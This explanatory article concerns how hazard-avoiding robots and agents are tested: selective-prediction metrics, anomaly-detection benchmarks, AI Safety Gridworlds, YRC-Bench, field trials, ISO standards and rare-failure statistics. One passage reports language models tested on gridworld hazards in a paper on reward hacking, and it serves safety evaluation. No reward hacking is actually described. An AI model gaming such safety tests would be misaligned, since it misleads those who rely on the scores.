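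Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model to ask better questions. It earned 0.3 points for each relevant question and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of missing facts it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on either database or programming tasks also improved its questions on the other, so it had learned something more general than a list of topics to ask about.

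Without the final bonus, these rewards make a question worthwhile whenever it has more than a 25% chance of being relevant. A vehicle's threshold would need to change with the danger and the length of the detour.

Trinh and colleagues did not test the method on robots or terrain. Each of their tasks came with a stored list of missing facts and correct answers, so the software could reward a relevant question immediately. For a flooded road, someone would have to measure the depth before the training system could check a person's answer.

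## How is this behaviour tested?

A test that counts only falls would give a perfect score to a robot that never moves. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) tested a simulated agent on small grids, each with one square of lava and one goal. It counted reaching the lava as an unacceptable failure and running out of time as an acceptable one, so an agent that stood still would have had no unacceptable failures. To detect such agents, the paper also reported the share of grids that the agent solved.

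A score for tests on real ground must include at least hazards entered, false stops, time lost and requests for help. Suppose four robots each have 1,000 trips to make, with one doubtful patch of ground on each trip. Twenty of the patches are dangerous. A detour adds 3 minutes, asking for help takes 1 minute and a cancelled trip counts as 60 minutes lost.

| Robot | Hazards entered | False stops | Requests for help | Time lost, not counting accidents |
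|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never leaves its base | 0 | 980 | 0 | 60,000 min |
| Crosses everything | 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goes round 319 patches | 1 | 300 | 0 | 957 min |
| Asks about the same 319 patches | 1 | 0 | 319 | 376 min |

If entering a hazard means 10 minutes stuck in mud, the robot that crosses everything does best, with a total loss of 200 minutes. If it means a fall that loses 10,000 minutes, the same robot loses 200,000 minutes and does worse than the one that stayed at home. The robot that asks then does best, losing 10,376 minutes. Any total depends on how bad the tester assumes a failure is, but readers can use the four counts to calculate a total from their own assumption.

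### Error rate against the share of cases acted on

It takes two measures to describe the judgement of a robot that can abstain. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases on which a system acts, and selective risk as the error rate among those cases. Requiring the robot to be more confident before it acts usually lowers both. The risk-coverage curve plots one against the other, and *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) traces it to El-Yaniv's work in 2010.

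Suppose a robot judges 100 patches of ground and gets 10 wrong. Its designer tries four confidence thresholds.

| Patches acted on | Errors among them | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 100% | 10% |
| 80 | 4 | 80% | 5% |
| 50 | 1 | 50% | 2% |
| 20 | 0 | 20% | 0% |

A designer who can tolerate a 2% error rate has to let the robot abstain on half the patches. A robot that never moves abstains on every patch, so its coverage is 0% and its selective risk is undefined (zero divided by zero).

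Researchers often reduce the curve to the area under it, which averages the selective risk over all levels of coverage. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) argues that a single confident error affects this average too much. Suppose two systems each judge ten patches. The first makes one error, on the patch where it is most confident. The second makes three, on its fifth, sixth and seventh most confident patches. The average selective risk is 29% for the first system and 20% for the second, so the second scores better despite making more errors.

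The paper's alternative measure divides the errors by all the patches instead of only those the system acted on. This gives the rate of silent failures, which are wrong judgements the system lets through. Averaged in the same way, the rate is 10% for the first system and 15% for the second.

I think the older measure has some merit for a robot near a cliff, because almost no threshold will remove an error the robot makes with full confidence. But a real robot runs at one threshold, or a few, so its designer learns more from the curve at those points than from either average. The designer should also weight errors by severity, since mistaking a shaft for a shadow is much worse than the reverse.

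### The usual detector scores

Researchers who test detectors of unfamiliar ground or objects mostly report three measures. One is the share of random pairs, each with one familiar and one unfamiliar example, in which the detector scores the unfamiliar example higher. The comparisons of autoencoders and density detectors use this measure.

Another measure is the false alarm rate at 95% detection. The tester lowers the threshold until the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar pixels, then measures what share of the familiar pixels it also flags. The tester needs labelled unfamiliar pixels to find this threshold. A robot in the field has none, so its real detection rate may be quite different from 95%.

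The third score, average precision, is the share of flagged pixels that really are unfamiliar, averaged over all detection rates. It tends to be lower when unfamiliar pixels are rare, because false alarms then make up more of the flags, as they did for rare patches of unfamiliar ground.

### Photographs of unfamiliar objects

SegmentMeIfYouCan, from 2021, is the best-known image benchmark for unfamiliar objects on roads. One part contains small obstacles on the road surface, and the other contains larger strange objects anywhere in the scene. Current methods have almost solved both, but the newer and larger ISSU benchmark is still hard for them.

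In *SAFe*, Delić, Runtas and colleagues (2026) compared their density detector with others, including an earlier method called UNO. For the ISSU rows below, their detector and UNO were both trained on street images from a collection other than ISSU.

| Test | SAFe: average precision | SAFe: false alarms at 95% detection | UNO: average precision | UNO: false alarms at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
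| SegmentMeIfYouCan, small obstacles | 95.5% | 0.04% | 93.2% | 0.2% |
| SegmentMeIfYouCan, larger objects | 95.9% | 4.1% | 96.3% | 2.0% |
| ISSU static images, obstacles | 93.8% | 1.7% | 66.3% | 90.8% |
| ISSU static images, other anomalies | 32.1% | 16.9% | 55.5% | 92.9% |

In the last row, UNO has the better average precision, but to catch 95% of the unfamiliar pixels it would have to flag 93% of the familiar ones. SAFe would flag 17%, which would still be too many for a car that braked at every alarm. A robot also has to detect where each object begins and ends. On OoDIS, a benchmark that scores separate objects instead of pixels, SAFe's average precision was between 18% and 42%.

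In *DriveOSS*, Yan, Bhanderi and colleagues (2026) extended this kind of test to three dimensions, using 52 real driving scenes, some at night or in rain and snow. They found that unseen objects were still a major challenge for current systems.

These benchmarks mostly test objects on the ground, so a method can score well by assuming the ground itself is harmless. SAFe uses SAM3 to outline everything that looks like road, pavement, terrain, vegetation or sky, then gives those areas the lowest anomaly score in the image. This removes false alarms caused by things such as drawings on the road. If SAM3 outlined flood water as road, the water would also get the lowest score.

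The benchmarks also don't account for time. They count a pixel the same whether or not the car could still stop before reaching what it shows. SAFe takes 7.7 seconds to process a large image, and a car at 40 mph covers 138 metres in that time, nearly three times the stopping distance in the earlier wet-road example. Delić and colleagues leave links to a vehicle's controls for future work.

Water benchmarks have similar gaps. Malone and colleagues drove their car by hand, so their recordings can show whether software would have detected a flood but not whether it would have stopped the car. They also give a network 100% on an image without water if it detects none. This properly rewards a network for not reporting water on a dry road, but if a quarter of the images showed no water, a network that never detected any would score 25% overall.

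Replaying recordings through new software has the same limitation. If the software would have braked or turned, the recording no longer shows what the sensors would have received. The tests of GlassGuard, for example, measured how much glass reached the map, not how often a robot hit a window.

### Lava and water in grid worlds

In a simulation, the agent's actions affect what happens next. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tests the safety of learning agents in a set of small worlds, two of which involve dangerous ground. In each, the agent moves one square at a time, loses 1 point per step and gains 50 for reaching the goal. An episode lasts at most 100 steps.

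In the lava world, the agent learns to cross a lava lake by a bridge. In the test, the bridge is one square higher or lower on the grid. Leike and colleagues trained the agent on only one layout because an agent that had practised on many would hardly find a new one unfamiliar. They suggest that an agent could pass either by watching for the lava and reacting to it or by learning a route that stays as far from it as possible.

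Leike and colleagues tested two learning methods of the time, A2C and Rainbow, after training each for a million steps. A2C scored −78.5 on average and Rainbow −72.5. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. An agent that stood still would have scored −100, which is worse than either method. Leike and colleagues accept that an agent that does nothing may score lower than one that reaches its goal unsafely, because the score covers both the task and its safety.

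The water world tests whether a robot stays dry while it is still learning, which a score taken only at the end of training would not show. The robot isn't waterproof and has to cross an island, and at every step it receives its distance from the nearest water. Both methods eventually found the goal, but only after entering the water more than 100 times, because neither had a way to use the distance as a limit.

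*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of these worlds, in episodes of 50 steps. The models had no special training and were given the grid and the available moves, but no description of the goal or the dangers.

| Model | Water world (maximum about 45) | Shifted lava world (maximum about 40) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.7 | −34.9 |
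| GPT-5-mini | 46.0 | −34.1 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 45.2 | −54.7 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 45.5 | −6.5 |

In the lava world, one model scored worse than the −50 it would have got by standing still for 50 steps. GPT-5-mini sometimes crossed safely. In one failure, it identified the lava but misjudged its own position and moved up while still below a lava square. A test of recognition alone would not have caught this wrong move.

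Newer models may well do better, but even a perfect score would show only that a model can avoid hazards marked on a complete map. Unknown ground is usually not marked. Leike and colleagues argue more generally that such tests can reveal a problem but cannot prove that there is none.

### YRC-Bench

*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) introduces YRC-Bench, a benchmark for deciding when to ask for help. YRC stands for "yield and request control". At every step, a rule chooses whether the agent, called the novice, or an expert controls the next movement. The rule also decides when the novice takes control back, which most earlier work left out.

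The benchmark has 19 environments, and all of them change after training.

| Set | Environments | Task | What changes in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniGrid | 3 | Cross a grid with lava or locked doors | The grid is larger |
| Procgen | 11 | Play a video game | The game moves from easy to hard |
| CLIPort | 5 | Sort, stack or pack objects with a robot arm | The objects have new shapes or colours |

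The novice masters the training version alone. In the test, it faces changed conditions and has help from an expert it has never worked with. The experts are programs that were trained on the test version in the grid worlds and video games, and that follow hand-written rules for the robot arm.

Each step under the expert's control has a price of

*α* × (the expert's average score per step),

where *α* runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the expert scores 10 points in 50 steps, or 0.2 per step, and the novice scores 4 by itself. If *α* is 0.5, handing over every step costs 5 points and leaves 5. A rule that hands over only 10 important steps might score 9 points and pay 1, which leaves 8. If *α* is 1, handing over everything leaves nothing, and the selective rule keeps 7. Danesh and colleagues tested each rule at six prices and combined the results into the area under a curve.

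A designer has to choose the rule before seeing the test conditions or the expert. Danesh and colleagues propose a rehearsal with substitutes:

1. The training environments take the place of the test.
2. The fully trained novice takes the place of the expert.
3. A novice with much less training takes the place of the real one. For the robot arm, it learned from 10 demonstrations instead of 100.
4. The designer tries many candidate rules in this rehearsal and keeps the best.

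The rehearsal requires a rough estimate of how poorly the novice will perform in the test. Danesh and colleagues left out environments where they could not make the weak novice match that performance, so the remaining 19 favour their approach.

Researchers compared 23 methods, and more than 2,600 rules in all, for deciding when a novice should ask an expert for help. The simplest methods always used the novice, always used the expert, or chose between them with equal probability at each step. Another asked at random but tuned how often it did so. Five methods asked when the novice's confidence fell below a threshold, each measuring confidence differently. Others used a novelty detector called Deep SVDD, which learns to map familiar observations into a small sphere and flags anything outside it.

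No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Random asking with a tuned frequency beat more sophisticated methods in several environments, and the confidence measures clearly beat Deep SVDD in 10. Danesh and colleagues suggest that simple confidence measures may be enough when a change affects how the agent should act more than how things look. A better novelty detector therefore does not necessarily lead to better questions.

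To find out how much the ordinary methods could still improve, researchers trained another program with access to the test environments and the expert. No designer would have this access in practice. On one packing task, the weakest version of this program scored 0.83, while the best ordinary method scored 0.73. The gaps on the other robot-arm tasks were larger.

The researchers then replaced one part of the ordinary methods at a time. Choosing between the candidate rules with perfect knowledge of the test helped little in most environments. Using more complex candidate rules helped substantially in 10 of the 19 environments. The rehearsal therefore worked fairly well, and the main weakness was that a single threshold is too simple a rule.

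The exceptions include LavaGap, a MiniGrid world in which the agent must find a gap in a wall of lava. Two simple methods came close to the best possible result there, one based on the gap between the novice's two most likely actions and the other on novelty. Danesh and colleagues think this is because deadly lava clearly separates confident moves from uncertain ones. The same might hold for a cliff the robot can see, but probably not for thin ice that looks like wet asphalt.

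They acknowledge that programs do not make mistakes the way human experts do, and that the penalty for asking for help is fixed. Neither assumption would hold for a fleet of cars in a storm, because the cars would compete for help from tired people who may misjudge the same water.

The score is also an average, so it can hide rare catastrophic failures. A rule that earns 9 points in every episode scores the same as one that earns 10 in nine episodes out of ten and nothing in the tenth, when the agent falls and is destroyed. The fall doesn't lower later scores, because each episode starts with an undamaged agent. Asking at random may look much worse on real ground, where the only time asking matters is just before the edge.

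### Trials on real ground

Field trials usually count whether the robot reached its goal, how fast it went and how often a person had to intervene. *Off-Road Navigation via Implicit Neural Representation of Terrain Traversability* (2025) also measured how hard the vehicle bounced. In one trial, a competing learned planner treated a log as safe to drive over, and a planner that used only the shape of the terrain rejected the surrounding grass and bushes, which left it no route. The paper's method succeeded in 2 of 3 attempts. In the third, a wheel struck the tree trunk and the vehicle lost track of its position.

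Three attempts can show that a method can work, but they are too few to estimate reliably how often it does. If two of the three succeed, the 95% confidence interval for the true success rate runs from 9% to 99%. The measures also affect one another. Bouncing increases with speed, so a slower vehicle gets a smoother ride on the same ground.

Intervention counts from different courses are hard to compare. The TravSUITE trials counted interventions over 1.4 kilometres of trail, while the tests of SALON counted them over five laps elsewhere. The count depends on the vehicle, the season, how soon the safety driver intervenes and how many hazards the course contains. Suppose one robot needs an intervention at 2 of the 4 ditches on a 10-kilometre course, and another needs one at 5 of the 50 ditches on a course of the same length. The first robot has fewer interventions per kilometre, but it failed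 at half of its ditches and the second failed at a tenth.

Running several methods on the same course on the same day removes much of this problem, but a cautious robot may still take a different route and never reach the ditch.

### What formal standards test

Many of the formal tests for mobile robots concern contact with people. ISO's test methods for personal care robots cover collision injury, the force of intended and unintended contact, noise, and surface temperature. They also set conditions for the surfaces the robot travels on during tests. The parent standard, ISO 13482 from 2014, has separate clauses on sensing objects and sensing the travel surface. The final draft of its replacement, *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, covers both personal and commercial use.

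ISO 3691-4 uses two cylinders to test whether driverless industrial trucks detect people. One is 200 millimetres across and 600 long and lies on the floor, and the other is 70 millimetres across and 400 tall and stands upright. Stopping for both does not show that a truck will detect a glass door or the edge of a loading bay. The laser scanners often fitted to these trucks must detect very dark targets for safety certification, but like other flat-scanning lidars, they can still miss glass and drop-offs. The standard partly addresses such hazards by requiring someone to prepare the area where the trucks run.

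IEC 63327 covers commercial floor-cleaning robots and leaves household robot vacuums to IEC 60335-2-2, so a robot cleaning beside a staircase in a shop can face different requirements from one cleaning beside the same kind of staircase in a home. iTeh Standards' *Automatische Bodenbehandlungsmaschinen für den gewerblichen Gebrauch*, a catalogue entry for the commercial standard, mentions detailed requirements for detecting obstacles, which may or may not include clear panes.

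A buyer therefore needs to know the test conditions as well as the name of the standard. For an edge, the test report should give the depth of the drop, the colour of the floor, and the robot's speed and angle of approach. The test should also include a black carpet, because a robot vacuum that refuses every dark surface would pass an edge test. The angle of approach also matters for glass. When there were objects behind the pane, changing the angle by 5 degrees halved the detection rate of Hopkins and colleagues' drone.

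### Why rare failures need so many trials

Even a perfect record can leave a lot of doubt. If a robot fails in a share *p* of its encounters with a hazard, and the encounters are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* of them without a failure is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

To show with 95% confidence that *p* is below some limit, the tester needs enough encounters that a robot exactly at the limit would have only a 5% chance of completing them all without a failure. The number needed is about 3 divided by the limit. For a limit of 1 in 1,000, it is exactly 2,995. If any failures occur during the test, the tester needs more encounters.

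| Failures during the test | Encounters needed to show a rate below 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6,300 |
| 3 | 7,800 |

The tester should choose the number of encounters in advance. A tester who adds encounters after each failure until the results look good enough will pass unsafe robots more than 5% of the time.

A good robot can also fail this test. If the test allowed no failures in 3,000 encounters, a robot that fails on average once in 10,000 would have a 26% chance of failing it.

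Independence between runs is the hardest condition to meet. Driving up to one puddle 3,000 times in one afternoon mostly shows how the robot handles that puddle. If a tester visits 30 flooded streets 100 times each, and the result at each street is the same every time, 3,000 runs without a failure count as only 30 independent runs, which show a failure rate below about 10%.

Ordinary service exposes cars to varied conditions but takes a long time. A fleet that encountered 10 dangerous floods a week would need nearly six years to encounter 3,000. Its software would change many times in that period, and strictly speaking, the count should restart after each change that affects how the cars respond to water.

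### Staged hazards, simulation and incident reports

Staging the hazard avoids most of the wait for one to occur naturally. A team that floods a test road can run dozens of approaches a day with a driver ready to brake. It can also measure how much room the vehicle left each time, which gives more information than a pass or a fail. For example, if a robot stops 1 metre from an edge on average, with a standard deviation of 20 centimetres, the edge is five standard deviations from its average stopping point. If the stopping distances follow a bell curve, the robot would go over less than once in 3 million approaches.

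That figure isn't credible, though, because the bell curve describes ordinary variation in braking, while a real fall is more likely to happen because a sensor misses the edge completely. Staged tests also include only the hazards that someone thought to build, and a team that tests on the same clean glass pane or flooded dip for months may tune its software to that particular hazard.

A simulator can produce thousands of different floods overnight, including ones too dangerous to stage. Its results apply to the real world only to the extent that its water, glass and sensors behave like real ones. Suppose 1 in every 200 real encounters involves something the simulator leaves out, such as a reflection that hides the water's edge, and the robot fails in half of those encounters. The robot's real failure rate is then at least 1 in 400, even if it completes millions of simulated runs without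 a failure. Testers can check for such omissions by staging some of the simulated cases on real ground and comparing both the sensor readings and the outcomes.

Incident reports cover unplanned hazards. US regulators have required companies to report certain crashes of automated vehicles since 2021, and the flood recall, 26E026, followed an accident. But these reports are written only after something has gone wrong, and crash reports may never include a car that stops safely but blocks a street for ten minutes.

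The reports also omit how many times the cars met a hazard, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Five cars driving into flood water in a year would be a failure rate of 10% if the fleet met 50 floods, but 0.1% if it met 5,000. To work out the rate, a regulator would need companies to record every flood their cars met, including those where the car stopped, turned round or asked for help.
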